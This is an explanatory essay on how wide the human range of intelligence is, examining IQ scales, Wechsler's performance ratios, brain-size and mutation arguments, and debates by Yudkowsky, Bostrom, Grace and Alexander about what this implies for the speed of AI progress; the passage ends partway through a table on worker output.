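# How Wide Is the Range of Human Intelligence? Chess, Training and the Human Yardstick for AI

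## What does it mean to call the human range wide or narrow?

The human range of intelligence is the spread between the weakest and the best performance that people achieve on mental tasks. Psychologists have studied differences in mental ability for more than a century, mostly to compare people. Writers on artificial intelligence also ask how large these differences are in absolute terms, because people tend to describe machines by human standards, saying, for example, that a program plays like a beginner or a champion. *How broad is the human cognitive spectrum?*, a discussion on the internet forum LessWrong, says that the breadth of the range affects how much time passes between AI useful enough to change the economy and AI capable enough to threaten human survival.

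Chess shows why the question is hard to answer. Players have an Elo rating, a measure of playing strength, and the difference between two players' ratings predicts the score between them. *The range of human intelligence*, a page by AI Impacts, a research group that studies how AI may develop, puts a beginner at around 800 and the world champion at 2800, a gap at which the champion wins practically every game. Yet the two players have nearly the same brain, at least compared with the brain of any other animal. The champion has usually studied chess since childhood, while the casual player learned the rules and plays now and then. So the gap may show how far apart human minds are, or it may mostly show what happens when only one of two similar minds studies chess for twenty years, and we can't tell which from the score of the match.

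### General intelligence and IQ

In 1904 the psychologist Charles Spearman found that people who do well on one kind of mental test tend to do well on others, even when the tests seem to have little in common. From this pattern psychologists infer a common factor, which they call general intelligence, or *g*. Deary, Cox and Hill (2021), in *Genetic variation, brain, and intelligence differences*, describe John Carroll's re-analysis of more than 400 studies. Carroll found positive correlations in every study, and a general component that accounted for around 40% of people's differences in performance, sometimes more. The rest is associated with narrower abilities such as memory or speed, skills specific to a single test, and error.

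The cause of the pattern remains unknown. The usual view is that *g* is a real attribute of a person that causes good or bad performance, but *Individual Differences in Attention and Intelligence* sets out the alternative that *g* is only a consequence of performance because it summarizes the scores. *Network Models for Cognitive Development and Intelligence* describes one such alternative theory, dating back to 1916, in which any two tests draw on some of the same basic mental processes. This overlap makes the scores correlate even if no single general ability lies behind them.

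This dispute matters less for the width of the human range than the fact that stretching or squeezing a scale leaves correlations unchanged. If every difference between people on every test shrank to a tenth of its size, including measurement errors, the tests would correlate exactly as before and *g* would still account for 40% of the variation. The evidence for *g* is strong, but it only shows how differences go together, so it can't be used to work out how big they are.

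An IQ is a test score on a scale with a mean of 100 and a standard deviation, the usual measure of spread, of 15. The word "quotient" comes from an older method, whose history *Binet's Error* (Anderson, 2017) recounts. Alfred Binet scored children by mental age, the age at which a given result would be average. William Stern then divided mental age by actual age and multiplied by 100. On Stern's formula, a six-year-old who performs like an average nine-year-old has an IQ of 150, which has a proportional meaning because the child's mental age is 1.5 times their actual age. The formula fails for adults because mental age stops rising somewhere between 14 and 18. The Wechsler tests, now the best-known adult scales, therefore score people by their distance from the average of a comparison group, so their scores lack this proportional meaning.

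Lenhard, Lenhard and Gary (2019), in *Continuous norming of psychometric tests*, explain how test makers turn answers into scores. They give the test to a large representative sample, rank the raw results within each age group, convert each rank to a percentile, and find where that percentile falls on a normal curve, the symmetrical bell shape. *Reliability and validity of the NeuroCognitive Performance Test, a web-based neuropsychological assessment* illustrates this with Trail Making A, a timed test in which people join numbered circles in order. Someone who finishes faster than about 84% of their age group gets 115, and someone faster than about 98% gets 130. These scores depend only on rank, so they would be the same whether the person beat the average time by two seconds or twenty.

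An IQ of 160 is four standard deviations above the mean and gives only a person's rank, which is about 1 in 31,600 on a normal curve. If everyone's distance from the average time on Trail Making A doubled, their ranks would stay the same, and so would their IQs once the test makers had drawn up new tables. Some tests instead use linear rescaling, which preserves the shape of the raw results. *The GRoNC*, a set of guidelines on reporting test scores, distinguishes this from conversions that force the results into a normal curve. In both cases the test makers choose the mean and the standard deviation, including the standard deviation of 15 used for IQ scores.

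IQ scores don't show how many times more intelligent one person is than another, but they are easily read that way. In the LessWrong discussion, one participant asked how much more intelligent than the median a person four standard deviations above it would be. Another multiplied 15 by the number of standard deviations, added the result to 100, and answered 1.6 times, with 0.7 times for a person two standard deviations below. The first participant objected that 15 is not a difference in raw scores, and that nobody knows what percentage difference in underlying ability it stands for. The objection is right, because the ratio depends on the scale. Psychologists also use T-scores, with a mean of 50 and a standard deviation of 10, and on that scale the same person scores 90 against 50, or "1.8 times" the median. On z-scores, with a mean of 0 and a standard deviation of 1, the scores are 4 and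 0, so the ratio is undefined. A commenter in the same thread made this mistake in arguing for a narrow human range, putting the most intelligent person alive about 6.4 standard deviations above average and calling this a little over twice the average.

The general theory behind the objection comes from the psychologist S. S. Stevens, whose *On the Theory of Scales of Measurement* (1946) classified scales by how their numbers can be changed without losing information. An ordinal scale, such as the hardness of minerals, gives only an order, so any change that keeps the order is allowed. On an interval scale, such as temperature in Celsius, equal differences mean equal amounts, but the zero is a convention. A ratio scale, such as length or a count of eggs, has a true zero, and "twice as much" is meaningful only on this kind of scale. Stevens gave a simple test: if a scale works just as well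 after a constant is added to every value, it is not a ratio scale. IQ is therefore not a ratio scale, since Wechsler could just as well have set the mean at 500.

Psychologists disagree about whether IQ scores do more than rank people. Haier (2014), in *Increased intelligence is a myth (so far)*, calls IQ an interval scale, on which equal differences in score should reflect equal differences in intelligence, yet he also denies that a rise from 100 to 103 equals a rise from 133 to 136. *A Misuse of IQ Scores* describes the scores as ordinal "at best". Michell (2008), in *Is Psychometrics Pathological Science?*, objects that psychometricians assume mental abilities are quantities without ever having tested the assumption. None of them treats IQ as a ratio scale. Haier says that no ratio scale of intelligence exists yet, and that a person with an IQ of 130 is not 30% smarter than one with an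 IQ of 100.

### Four senses of "wide"

If IQ cannot settle how wide the range is, one has to say what one would measure instead. Writers on the subject mean at least four different things:

1. The ratio between people on a measure with a true zero, such as seconds or items recalled.
2. The distance between people, compared with the distance from the weakest of them down to other animals.
3. The distance between people, compared with the room above the best of them.
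4. The effort needed to build a machine that covers the distance from weak to best.

Ratios are the most concrete of these. AI Impacts notes that the fastest runners are about twice as fast as mediocre ones over 100 metres and about four times as fast over a mile, so even in running the answer depends on the distance. Mental tasks are harder to compare this way because a score of zero often doesn't mean zero ability. In one year of the Putnam, a very hard mathematics competition for American and Canadian undergraduates, somebody scored 100 and a third of the entrants scored nothing, though they still knew a great deal of mathematics. Stevens thought that the human attributes psychologists measure usually vary little compared with their total amount, and he likened them to temperature in everyday life. A freezing day and a hot day of 30 degrees feel very different, but measured from absolute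 zero the hot day is only 11% warmer. This may not be true of intelligence, and Stevens offered no measurements to show that it is.

One participant in the LessWrong discussion compared humans with animals using a 1960s experiment on picking the odd one out among several objects. As he reported it, monkeys needed 1,470 trials to learn the task, chimpanzees 1,310, children aged four to six 760, and the best humans 138. He concluded that the gap between the best and worst humans is comparable to the gap between the worst humans and monkeys. The two gaps are similar in number of trials (622 against 710), but the human gap is much larger as a ratio (5.5 against 1.9). The "worst humans" here are also small children, so a good part of the human gap is due to age. He cautioned that this was a single old paper, and it seems right to give it little weight.

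Choosing tasks that almost nobody can do creates a different problem. The opening post of that discussion argued that at feats like discovering general relativity, the median person is closer to a chimpanzee, or a rock, than to the best humans, because he or she cannot do them at all. A commenter pointed out that this argument is circular. These feats are famous because almost nobody can do them, so they would separate the best from the rest however narrow the human range was. The author accepted the objection.

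There is less evidence about how far performance can exceed the best human's, and AI Impacts does not address the question. The LessWrong post suggests that in chess the best humans are closer to perfect play than to the median human. This may be true, but nobody has solved chess, so nobody can say exactly how far perfect play is above the best humans. In other tasks, machines can clearly go far beyond any human. For example, any cheap computer can store more digits than a person could memorise in a lifetime.

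Measuring the range by the effort needed to build a machine that crosses it is most directly relevant to AI forecasts, and this is the measure that AI Impacts mainly cares about. It reports that chess programs took roughly forty years to climb from a rating of 1300 to 2800. Others would measure the range in computing power rather than years. tickybob (2025), in *How many OOMs of compute span the human range?*, asked how many orders of magnitude, or factors of ten, separate the bottom of the range from the top. A commenter replied that one can infer little about intelligence from computing power alone.

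The human range can be narrow in some of these four senses and wide in others. Suppose a chimpanzee scores 10 on an ability with a true zero, a weak human adult scores 90, the best human scores 100, and the laws of physics allow a million. The best human is only 1.1 times as good as the weak one. The ten-point gap between them is small compared with the 80 points between the weak adult and the chimpanzee, and tiny compared with the 999,900 points between the best human and the physical limit. Even so, engineers might need forty years to get a machine from 90 to 100 if the methods that brought it to 90 stopped working there. If the physical limit were 101 instead, the same ten-point gap would be ten times the room above the best human.

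People arguing over the human range often show that it is wide in one of these ways and conclude that it is wide in another. AI Impacts cites William Shockley's finding that the most productive researchers in a laboratory often produced at least ten times as much as the least productive. It suggests that the range from mediocre ability to genius may therefore be many times larger than the range below mediocre. This holds for output, since a researcher who produces a tenth as much as the most productive one is only a tenth of the way up the scale. It does not follow for ability because, as AI Impacts itself notes, it is unclear how much of such gaps comes from general ability and how much from learning, non-cognitive skills, or separate mental skills that have little to do with each other.

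### How unequal training hides the width of ability

A commenter in the LessWrong discussion observed that a thousand years ago the median human could not write or do arithmetic. Most people now can, because of schooling. Anyone measuring arithmetic skill in the year 1000 would have found a few clerks and merchants far above everyone else, and could easily have attributed the gap to innate ability.

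A small model makes the problem exact. Let a person's skill be the sum of two parts, ability and training:

skill = ability + training

If ability and training are unrelated, so that able people train no more than others, their variances (the squares of their standard deviations) add up to the variance of skill. If ability has a variance of 1 and training a variance of 9, skill has a variance of 10. Ability then has a *variance share* of 10%, meaning that a tenth of the differences in skill in this population goes with differences in ability. If everyone instead gets identical training, the variance of training drops to 0 and the variance of skill to 1, so ability's share rises to 100% even though nobody's ability has changed.

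A variance share describes a population and its circumstances, but it doesn't show how wide the range of ability is. If the variance of ability rose from 1 to 100 and that of training from 9 to 900, people would be ten times as far apart in ability, but the share due to ability would still be 10%. A share also tends to make the effect of ability seem smaller than it is, because variance is the square of the standard deviation. With a share of 10%, the standard deviation of ability is a third of that of training, and ability correlates with skill at about 0.32, which is modest but not negligible.

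In this model, a champion might stand 12 points above a casual player, with 2 points from ability and 10 from training, or 6 from each. Their games would go the same way in both cases, so playing more of them wouldn't help us distinguish the two. We would need to know how each player had trained, or how well each could play after the same training.

The model is much too simple. Able people may well train more, because they enjoy winning or because a coach picks them out, and then part of the variation in skill is due to ability and training jointly. If the two correlated at 0.5 in the first example, the variance of skill would be 13 instead of 10, and there is no neutral way to divide the extra 3 between them. Ability and training may also multiply each other rather than add. Training may even change ability. Deary and colleagues think that intelligence probably leads people to get more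 education, and that education appears to have a smaller effect on intelligence. The model also leaves out luck, motivation and talents that help only at chess. Finally, it depends on the assumption that skill and ability come in equal units, because on Stevens's account one cannot properly compute a variance from a ranking alone. Michell says nobody has tested this assumption.

Shares of variance also change in real data, as the example suggests. Deary and colleagues report that genetic differences account for about 70% of the variation in intelligence test scores among adults, but for as little as 20 to 30% in some samples of children. Genetic differences are not the same as "ability" in the model, and unequal training may not be why the share changes with age. But children keep the same genes as they grow up, so a share that rises this much cannot be a fixed measure of how far apart people's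 genes place them.

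## Does the similarity of human brains show that the range is narrow?

Test scores can't measure how far apart people are in intelligence, so some writers have compared brains instead. The best-known attempt is *My Childhood Role Model* (2008), an essay by Eliezer Yudkowsky, who writes about the risks of AI. Yudkowsky draws two scales of intelligence. The first runs from the "village idiot" at the left end to Einstein at the right. On the second, a mouse, a chimpanzee, the village idiot and Einstein all sit near the left end, and the scale continues far beyond them. He thinks people use the first scale in everyday life because they only deal socially with other people.

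He puts the village idiot and Einstein so close together because both have a prefrontal cortex, a hippocampus and a cerebellum. He describes any genetic differences between them as minor "engine tweaks". The difference in brain design between the village idiot and a chimpanzee is far larger, he argues, and a chimpanzee couldn't tell the idiot from Einstein.

When Yudkowsky showed this diagram at a conference in 2006, the cognitive scientist Douglas Hofstadter said that it seemed wrong and that Einstein should be way off on the right. Yudkowsky took this as a failure to imagine anything much smarter than Einstein. He would put things like a "Jupiter Brain", a computer the size of a planet, at the right end of the line. But Hofstadter may have thought only that Einstein was far above the village idiot, which doesn't rule out minds far smarter than Einstein.

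The essay is mainly about the room above human intelligence. Most of the minds Yudkowsky places there come from science fiction, and he admits that arguing from fiction is a fallacy. His better evidence is how badly the brain does some simple things, such as multiplying two three-digit numbers without paper. The philosopher Nick Bostrom gives more concrete evidence in *Superintelligence* (2014). Neurons fire at most about 200 times a second, while a microprocessor runs at about 2 billion cycles a second. Nerve signals travel at 120 metres a second or less, while computer parts can exchange signals at the speed of light. These figures make it hard to believe that the best human brain is close to a physical limit, though they don't measure intelligence. So the human range is probably narrow compared with the room above it, but this doesn't tell us whether it is also narrow compared with the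 distance down to a chimpanzee.

Yudkowsky relies on anatomy to argue that the range is narrow. One commenter on the essay pointed out that the same reasoning would make the distance from a mouse to Einstein tiny, since mice also have a prefrontal cortex, a hippocampus and a cerebellum. A mouse brain differs from a human brain in many other ways, but answering the objection with those differences requires some measure of how much each one counts.

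Another commenter, Anna Salamon, asked whether the line was supposed to measure the effort needed to design a mind or what the mind can accomplish. She thought the gap between chimpanzees and humans was obviously much larger than the gap between humans in design effort, because the genetic differences took far longer to evolve. She found this less obvious for accomplishments, especially if one compares differences rather than ratios. Yudkowsky accepted the distinction but doubted that the two scales would differ as much as the commenters supposed.

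He also didn't want the line to measure accomplishments, because they depend on circumstances. If one of two identical Einsteins spends his life in an asylum, he will produce less physics with the same brain. Yudkowsky then imagined a virus that kills so many clever people that the whole distribution of IQ shifts down by one standard deviation. He expected the next generation to have physicists anyway. Some would have managed a McDonald's before the virus, but after it adults would call them bright from an early age and educate them accordingly. This repeats the point about unequal training, and it's plausible that many more people could become physicists than do. But a thought experiment can't settle whether they would be as good as the physicists they replaced, which is the question in dispute.

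A later comment shows that the gaps between the same brains can look narrow or wide depending on which abilities count most. If recognizing objects and finding one's way around count most, Einstein, an average person and a chimpanzee are all close together. If language counts most, the two humans are close and the chimpanzee is far behind. If theoretical physics counts most, Einstein is far ahead, and the average person is close to the chimpanzee and the mouse.

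### From a short distance to a short time

Many readers took Yudkowsky's second line as a forecast that AI would go from village idiot to Einstein almost at once. The 2008 essay makes no such forecast, but the readers didn't invent it. Bostrom quotes another passage by Yudkowsky, who imagines AI creeping past mice and chimpanzees while people still dismiss it as dumb. It then crosses the gap from the dumbest human to the cleverest in about a month. Bostrom prints a version of the diagram next to this, and his caption goes further. It will "almost certainly" take longer, he writes, to build a machine as smart as a village idiot than to improve that machine until it is much smarter than any human. (In 2025 Yudkowsky wrote that he had underestimated the distance between the two.)

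The forecast treats AI progress as travel along the line. Suppose engineers cover 100 units of distance in ten years at a steady speed, and the human range is one unit long. They will cross it in about five weeks. This only works if equal distances on the line take equal effort, and that is where brain anatomy is a doubtful guide. Bostrom's own way of writing the speed of progress makes the problem easier to see:

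rate of change in intelligence = optimization power / recalcitrance

Optimization power is the amount of skilled effort that goes into improving a system, and recalcitrance is how hard the system is to improve. For a given amount of optimization power, AI will cross the human range in a month only if recalcitrance is low in that range. The similarity of human brains doesn't show whether it is low.

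A participant in *Superintelligence 6*, an online reading group's discussion of Bostrom's chapter, made a similar criticism. If all machines below human level seem equally dumb to people, they will underestimate how fast AI is improving, and human-level AI will surprise them. But their surprise doesn't make it any easier to improve AI beyond that level. Bostrom is more careful in the main text than in his caption, and concludes that it's hard to predict how difficult it will be to improve the algorithms of a human-level AI.

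He has other reasons to expect fast progress. For example, a machine that reads as well as a ten-year-old, but far faster, might master the Library of Congress within weeks. Someone in the reading group asked why such a machine wouldn't already have read most of the internet on its way to human level. That is roughly what happened with today's language models, which learn from enormous amounts of text before they can do anything useful.

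### Broken rocket cars

Katja Grace (2015), in *Making or breaking a thinking machine*, accepts that human brains are very similar but denies that we can learn much about engineering from this. She argues that the cleverest people need not have better-designed brains, since they may have better instances of the same design.

Her analogy is a yard full of rocket cars that look almost identical, though some reach a few hundred miles an hour and others can barely crawl. You are building your own car, which is still slower than the slowest car in the yard. The similarity of the cars in the yard doesn't mean that yours will soon go at rocket speed once it reaches two miles an hour. A slow rocket car with a broken fuel tank already contains nearly all the design work of a fast one, so a mechanic can fix it in an afternoon. Going from the first car that manages two miles an hour to a rocket car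 might take two centuries.

Grace gives the extreme example of a dead person's brain, which can closely resemble a living person's. AI passed the level of a dead human long ago, and nobody took this as a sign that it was about to pass living humans.

One commenter objected that a dead brain isn't really similar to a living one, because it lacks the electrical activity that matters most. Grace agreed and replied that this was her point. Brains can look alike and still differ in important ways, and this may also be true of clever and less clever living brains. The commenter also asked whether computers might quickly become better instances of a single design. Grace answered that broken things are easy to mend because somebody already has a working design, whereas the best AI at any time is the best that anyone has managed to design. This answer has held up less well than the rest of her argument.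 Without mending a broken machine or inventing a new one, developers have since greatly improved language models by training broadly similar networks with more parameters and more data.

Another commenter thought chimpanzees might be closer to us than people assume, and guessed that the best of 10,000 chimpanzees could match a person with an IQ of 70 on Raven's Matrices, a test of abstract patterns. Grace replied that the distance from a chimpanzee to Einstein could still be large if the human range is wide. But she granted that if evolution had selected only weakly for intelligence, the best chimpanzee and the best human should be fairly close, since improvements in design would account for the distance between them. Comparing the best of each species seems to suit her purposes better than comparing Einstein with the village idiot, because it leaves out most of the damage on both sides.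 The remaining difference is closer to the work an engineer would have to do.

### How harmful mutations keep people different

Grace also gives a reason to expect people to vary in ability, however hard it is to design a mind. Children are born with new mutations, some of which slightly harm the brain. Natural selection removes these only gradually, so every generation carries some of them.

A simple model shows how this works. Let each child have on average U new mutations that lower ability a little, and let selection remove a fraction s of all such mutations in each generation, because their carriers have slightly fewer children. The stock stops growing when losses equal gains, which happens when the average person carries U/s mutations. If U is 1 and s is 0.01, that is 100 mutations. Chance gives some people more than others, and in the simplest version the standard deviation is the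 square root of the average, here 10. A lucky person might then carry 80 and an unlucky one 120. If each mutation costs c points of ability, the standard deviation of ability is:

c × √(U/s)

The numbers are invented, but nothing in the formula depends on how hard it is to design a better brain, so people would differ in this way however hard it was. Grace allows one exception, in which the harm done by a typical mutation is closely related to the difficulty of designing a slightly cleverer human. The spread would then be some evidence about design.

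The genetic differences that make some people cleverer than others may be mostly breakages, and it's easier to break a machine than to improve it. This weakens the argument that AI progress will be fast because small changes to an AI will matter as much as small genetic changes do in people. It also weakens the argument that progress will be slow because people differ enormously, so a great deal of engineering must lie between the weakest and the best. AI Impacts adds that similar brains don't show that the range of performance is narrow, since runners have nearly identical bodies and the worst are still much slower than the best. It suggests that other causes of the differences would be more informative. For example, if people became much cleverer by spending more energy on thinking, this would suggest that making a mind bigger improves it a great deal.

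The formula explains why people differ, but we can't use it to calculate by how much until someone measures c, U and s. *Those evenings of the brain when not a moon disclose a sign*, which summarizes studies of hundreds of thousands of people, reports that hundreds of genetic variants are associated with intelligence, each with a very small effect. So a car with hundreds of slightly worn parts would be a better analogy than one with a broken fuel tank. But such studies mostly detect common variants, while new harmful mutations are usually rare, so the results fit the mutation theory without showing how much of the variation it explains. *Scaling laws vs individual differences*, a forum post that compares people with AI models, treats the mutation theory as one possible explanation among several, which is about as much as this evidence supports.

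If the theory is right, even Einstein's brain was slightly damaged by mutations. In the model, a person with none of the 100 mutations would have the same brain design as everyone else but stand ten standard deviations above the average, far beyond anyone who has ever lived. This assumes that the mutations' effects keep adding up at extremes nobody has observed, which may well be false.

### Why might the human range be wide?

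Scott Alexander writes in *Where The Falling Einstein Meets The Rising Mouse* (2017) that he found Yudkowsky's argument convincing until he saw how long machines took to get from mediocre human play to the best human play at games. Grace had collected histories of this progress and discussed them in *The slow traversal of 'human-level'*. Alexander looks for an explanation of why machines took so long to cross the human range even though human brains are so similar.

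He accepts that mutations explain why people vary, but objects that the difference between a mouse and an average person still seems immeasurably greater than the difference between that person and Einstein. This is a fair objection, because the mutation theory doesn't establish how wide the human range is compared with anything else.

Perhaps, then, brains are not built for chess. Alexander imagines a girl with a $5,000 gaming computer that her parents have locked so that it only runs *Minecraft*. She needs a calculator, so she builds one out of blocks inside the game. It manages only a couple of operations a second, however fast the computer is. A weak chess player may likewise have a powerful brain but be able to use very little of its power for chess, while a strong player has found a way to use more. On this view, people could differ widely at chess even if their brains differ little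 in what they can do.

Alexander rejects this explanation because of driving, which uses vision and movement, things brains evolved to do. If it were right, people should all drive about equally well, yet in 2017 self-driving cars seemed to him to have stalled somewhere between the worst human drivers and the best. This is a weak objection, because his examples of bad drivers are drunk people and untrained children, whose bad driving comes from drink and lack of practice.

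A commenter on his post gave a better example of how much performance can vary with similar hardware. An average adult does far better than a newborn baby on Raven's Matrices, because the baby can't even make out the shapes, yet the commenter thought the baby had, if anything, the better hardware. The comparison is imperfect because a baby's brain still has a lot of growing to do. But much of the difference comes from learning, so people with similar brains could still perform very differently because of what they have learned.

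Alexander also considers whether machines are ever "in the human range". A self-driving car may have faster reflexes than any person and never get lost, but still handle ice or a stray animal badly. Its average performance then falls within the range of human drivers, although it drives like none of them. *Artificial Intelligence as Strange Intelligence*, a philosophy paper, describes a related problem with placing AI on a single scale. Narrow AI appears below humans on such a scale, even if it beats them at particular tasks, because it can do so few. Alexander is still puzzled that the average lands inside the human range so often. One of his commenters answered that people only hold contests where both sides have a chance, so nobody stages a match between a person and a computer at compiling spreadsheets. This seems right, and it means that the contests we remember are a poor sample of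 the tasks machines can do.

Alexander's favorite explanation is that the human range really is wide, because humans are so far above other animals that a person can be much less intelligent than Einstein and still more intelligent than a chimpanzee. He imagines a "Zoological IQ" on which a mouse scores 10, a chimpanzee 20, the village idiot 50, an average person 100 and Einstein 200. If a project takes five years to reach the chimpanzee's 20 points and continues at the same speed, it needs another 45 years to reach Einstein, and more than 37 of those fall between the village idiot and Einstein. Alexander made up the scores to show that the idea is coherent, which they do, and he then looks at brain size to find out whether anything like them is true.

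### What brain size can and can't show

Alexander starts with the encephalization quotient, which relates an animal's brain size to its body size. A mouse has about 0.5, a chimpanzee 2.5 and a human 7.5. The step from mouse to chimpanzee is larger as a ratio (5 against 3), but the step from chimpanzee to human is larger as a difference (5 against 2). Alexander says he doesn't know which comparison to use. These figures are averages for whole species, so neither comparison measures how much people differ from each other.

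To compare people, he uses a sample of 46 adult European-American men, whose brains ranged from 1,050 to 1,500 cubic centimetres. Chimpanzee brains range from 275 to 500. He concludes that the gap between the largest and smallest human brains is about the same as the gap between the smallest human brain and a chimpanzee's. This is only loosely true, because the human gap is 450 cubic centimetres and the gap to chimpanzees is between 550 and 775. The human gap is much smaller as a ratio, since the largest human brain is 1.4 times the size of the smallest, while the smallest is at least 2.1 times the size of a chimpanzee's.

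A more basic problem is that nobody has shown that the man with the smallest brain resembled a village idiot or that the man with the largest resembled Einstein. Alexander calls brain size a very weak proxy for intelligence. Bostrom notes that a sperm whale's brain is about five times the size of a human's. One of Yudkowsky's commenters cited Richard Dawkins for the claim that the novelist Anatole France had a brain of less than 1,000 cubic centimetres, smaller than any in Alexander's sample. Alexander thinks brain size probably understates the human range, since most harmful mutations would make a brain work less well without making it smaller. If he is right, that is a reason to stop using brain size, but it doesn't tell us how wide the range is.

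He tries to make a wide range less surprising by suggesting that perhaps humans are to intelligence what whales are to size. The difference in size between a bacterium and an elephant, he says, is smaller than the difference between two subspecies of blue whale. This is true only of absolute differences. An elephant is more than a million billion times as heavy as a bacterium, and the ratio between any two subspecies of blue whale is far smaller.

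Even if Alexander is right that the range is wide, AI could still cross it quickly. His example assumes a steady speed, at which a wide range takes a long time to cross. But if evolution took humans so far beyond chimpanzees in such a short time, he says, then intelligence may be easy to scale up once the basic design works. He compares it to the hydrogen bomb, which was very hard to invent but is easy to make bigger by adding more hydrogen. He admits that the AI of 2017 wasn't this easy to scale up, and that building a better chess engine still took a lot of work.

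## How far apart are people on measures with a true zero?

Brain volume has a true zero, but it is a poor guide to what a person can do. It makes more sense to measure performance itself, in a unit that gives "twice as much" a meaning, such as seconds or digits. The best-known attempt is *The Range of Human Capacities* (Wechsler, 1935), by David Wechsler, who later designed the adult IQ tests that carry his name. Wechsler claimed that human variability has definite limits, and his figures suggest that people differ much less than they usually think.

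### Wechsler's ratios

Wechsler collected some ninety studies, the smallest with about 200 people and the largest with nearly 100,000. They covered height, pulse, the weight of the heart and kidneys, running, tapping, card sorting and memory. For each measure he took the 2nd and the 999th person in every thousand and divided the higher value by the lower. William Stephenson's 1936 review of the book lists some of the results:

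| Measure | Higher value divided by lower |
|---|---|
| Body temperature | 1.04 |
| Calcium in the blood | 1.26 |
| Neck circumference | 1.53 |
| Pulse rate | 1.86 |
| High jump | 2.02 |
| IQ | 2.30 |
| Body weight | 2.44 |
| Card sorting | 2.50 |
| Substitution test (replacing symbols according to a key) | 3.81 |

The ratios between people are small, and they tend to rise as tasks get more complex. Gwern, a pseudonymous essayist, says the range is surprisingly often about two to three times. He has yet to find a quantitative explanation of why it isn't ten or a hundred times.

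Wechsler left out the first and the thousandth person because extreme values are prone to error. He didn't use the standard deviation, since very little of his data followed a normal curve. Stephenson accepted this approach, but it excludes the people discussed in arguments about village idiots and Einsteins. In a country of 100 million, the top thousandth is 100,000 people.

How much this matters depends on the shape of the distribution. Suppose the logarithm of some measure follows a normal curve, and a person three standard deviations above the middle scores 2.5 times as high as a person three below. Comparing people six standard deviations above and below doubles the distance on the logarithmic scale, which squares the ratio to 6.25. That is still far below a hundred, even though only about one person in a billion lies beyond that point at each end. Real people don't follow such a curve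 at the bottom, though. AI Impacts points out that some comatose people fail at almost any mental task, and a ratio can't be calculated when the lower score is zero.

Body temperature and IQ shouldn't be in the list, because neither is on a ratio scale. If body temperature were measured from absolute zero, its ratio would be less than 1.01. Many IQs in 1935 still came from Stern's formula, which divides mental age by actual age, but a mental age isn't an amount of intelligence. Without IQ, the only mental measures left in the table are card sorting and the substitution test.

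Stephenson thought Wechsler would have found very different figures if he had looked more widely. About 400 students a year took an intelligence test to enter University College London, and by Stephenson's account the 2nd and 999th person in a thousand scored 50 and 400, a ratio of 8. He believed that a more varied group would raise the ratio into the hundreds, and that the result depended entirely on the unit chosen.

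He was right about the unit, but that also undermines his own figure. If the examiners added 50 questions that everyone could answer, the scores would become 100 and 450, a ratio of 4.5. If they removed the 50 questions that the weaker student could answer, that student would score zero. A count of right answers has a zero, but the examiners decide how much ability that zero stands for. The London test also had a time limit for each question, which can turn a small difference in speed into a huge difference in score. If the limit is 20 seconds, a student who always needs 19 seconds will answer every question and one who always needs 21 seconds will answer none, although the first is only about 10% faster.

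*David Wechsler on cognitive capacity*, a post from psychologist Eric Turkheimer's Genetics and Human Agency project, criticizes Wechsler's use of the word "capacity". A car trunk's capacity is how much luggage it could hold, but Wechsler used the word to mean ability, which is more like the number of suitcases in the trunk now. His ratios therefore compare how people performed with whatever practice they already had. This may not matter much for card sorting, because hardly anyone practises it. A ratio of 2.5 there is probably closer to a difference in ability than any gap between chess players is, but it applies only to sorting cards.

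### Digits, seconds and words

Digit span, the longest string of digits a person can repeat after one presentation, is about the cleanest mental measure with a true zero. *Some Memory Span Test Problems* gives the results of a first-year psychology class in 1921. The weakest student managed 5 digits and the best 12, a ratio of 2.4, which is in line with Wechsler. The average was 8.18. When students repeated the digits backwards, scores ranged from 4 to 10, a ratio of 2.5. When the class retook the forward test three months later, the average had risen to 8.9, but the lowest and highest scores were again 5 and 12.

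This was one class of students a century ago, and the whole population must vary more. Gwern puts the typical backward digit span at about 4.5 and guesses that the standard deviation is under one digit, but gives no source for either figure. He takes this as a sign of a narrow range. But if the standard deviation were one digit, people three standard deviations below and above the average would have spans of 1.5 and 7.5 digits. That is a ratio of 5, which is large because the average is so close to zero. These figures are for untrained people, and memory experts can reach hundreds of digits with practice.

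Even on a measure with a true zero, the ratio between two people depends on what we count. The best student in the class remembered 12 digits, 2.4 times as many as the weakest, who remembered 5. However, there are ten million times as many possible strings of 12 digits as of 5, so if we count possible strings instead, the ratio is ten million. Digits seem the more sensible unit, because a computer also needs about twice as much memory to store a string twice as long, but the data alone don't justify that choice.

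Reaction time has a true zero that nobody can get near. Gwern says people take 20 to 100 milliseconds to react to a bright light, which is too low. Most people need about 200 milliseconds or more to press a button, and sprint officials treat anything under 100 as a false start. The larger problem is that part of this time has little to do with thinking. Suppose one person takes 200 milliseconds and another takes 300, a ratio of 1.5. If nerve signals and moving a finger take up 150 milliseconds for each, the remaining times are 50 and 150, a ratio of 3. Seconds are a ratio scale for time, but measuring mental speed requires first working out how much of the time is mental.

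The number of words a person knows also has a true zero. Gwern guesses that most people know perhaps 25,000 of the millions of words in English, which shows how many more words a person could learn but not how much people differ. To measure the differences, researchers have to decide whether "run" and "running" are one word or two, and then estimate each person's total from a sample, because nobody can test every word. The score on a short vocabulary test depends on which words the test makers picked, so a zero doesn't mean that someone knows no words. Part of the gap in vocabulary also comes from how much people have read and heard.

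### Much larger gaps in output

Wechsler thought that a genius has only slightly more capacity than a merely superior person, but that this difference leads to vast differences in what they produce. Studies of output find much larger gaps than he found. In *On the Statistics of Individual Variations of Productivity in Research Laboratories* (1957), the physicist Shockley counted scientific publications and found that some researchers produced them at least fifty times as fast as others. AI Impacts gives a more cautious figure of at least ten times. Shockley noted that people differ far less in how fast they run a mile or talk.

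Some of this gap is due to chance, because the counts are small. Zener (1968), in *An Analysis of Scientific Productivity*, describes a typical laboratory from Shockley's data, where more than a third of the staff had published nothing in four years. If a laboratory's researchers were identical and each published one paper every four years on average, at random times, about 37% of them would publish nothing in any given four years. So the zeros don't show that a third of the staff were incapable of research. But chance can't explain how much the most productive researchers published. The luckiest 2% in the hypothetical laboratory would write only about 8% of the papers, whereas in Zener's example a very small fraction of the staff wrote a major fraction of them.

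Ordinary jobs show smaller gaps. *Individual differences in output variability as a function of job complexity* (Hunter, Schmidt and Judiesch, 1990) reports that the standard deviation of workers' output was about 19% of the average in simple jobs, 32% in jobs of medium complexity and 48% in complex ones. These figures exclude sales, where the spread was considerably larger. Hunter and colleagues adjusted them for measurement error, which makes workers look further apart than they are, and for range restriction, which makes workers look closer together because employers don't hire or keep the weakest.

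To compare these percentages with Wechsler's ratios, one has to assume a shape for the distribution. If the logarithm of output follows a normal curve, workers three standard deviations above and below the middle differ by these amounts:

| Complexity of the job | Standard deviation, as a share of average output | Ratio of highest to lowest |
|---|---|---|
| Low | 19% | 3.1 |
| Medium | 32% | 6.5 |
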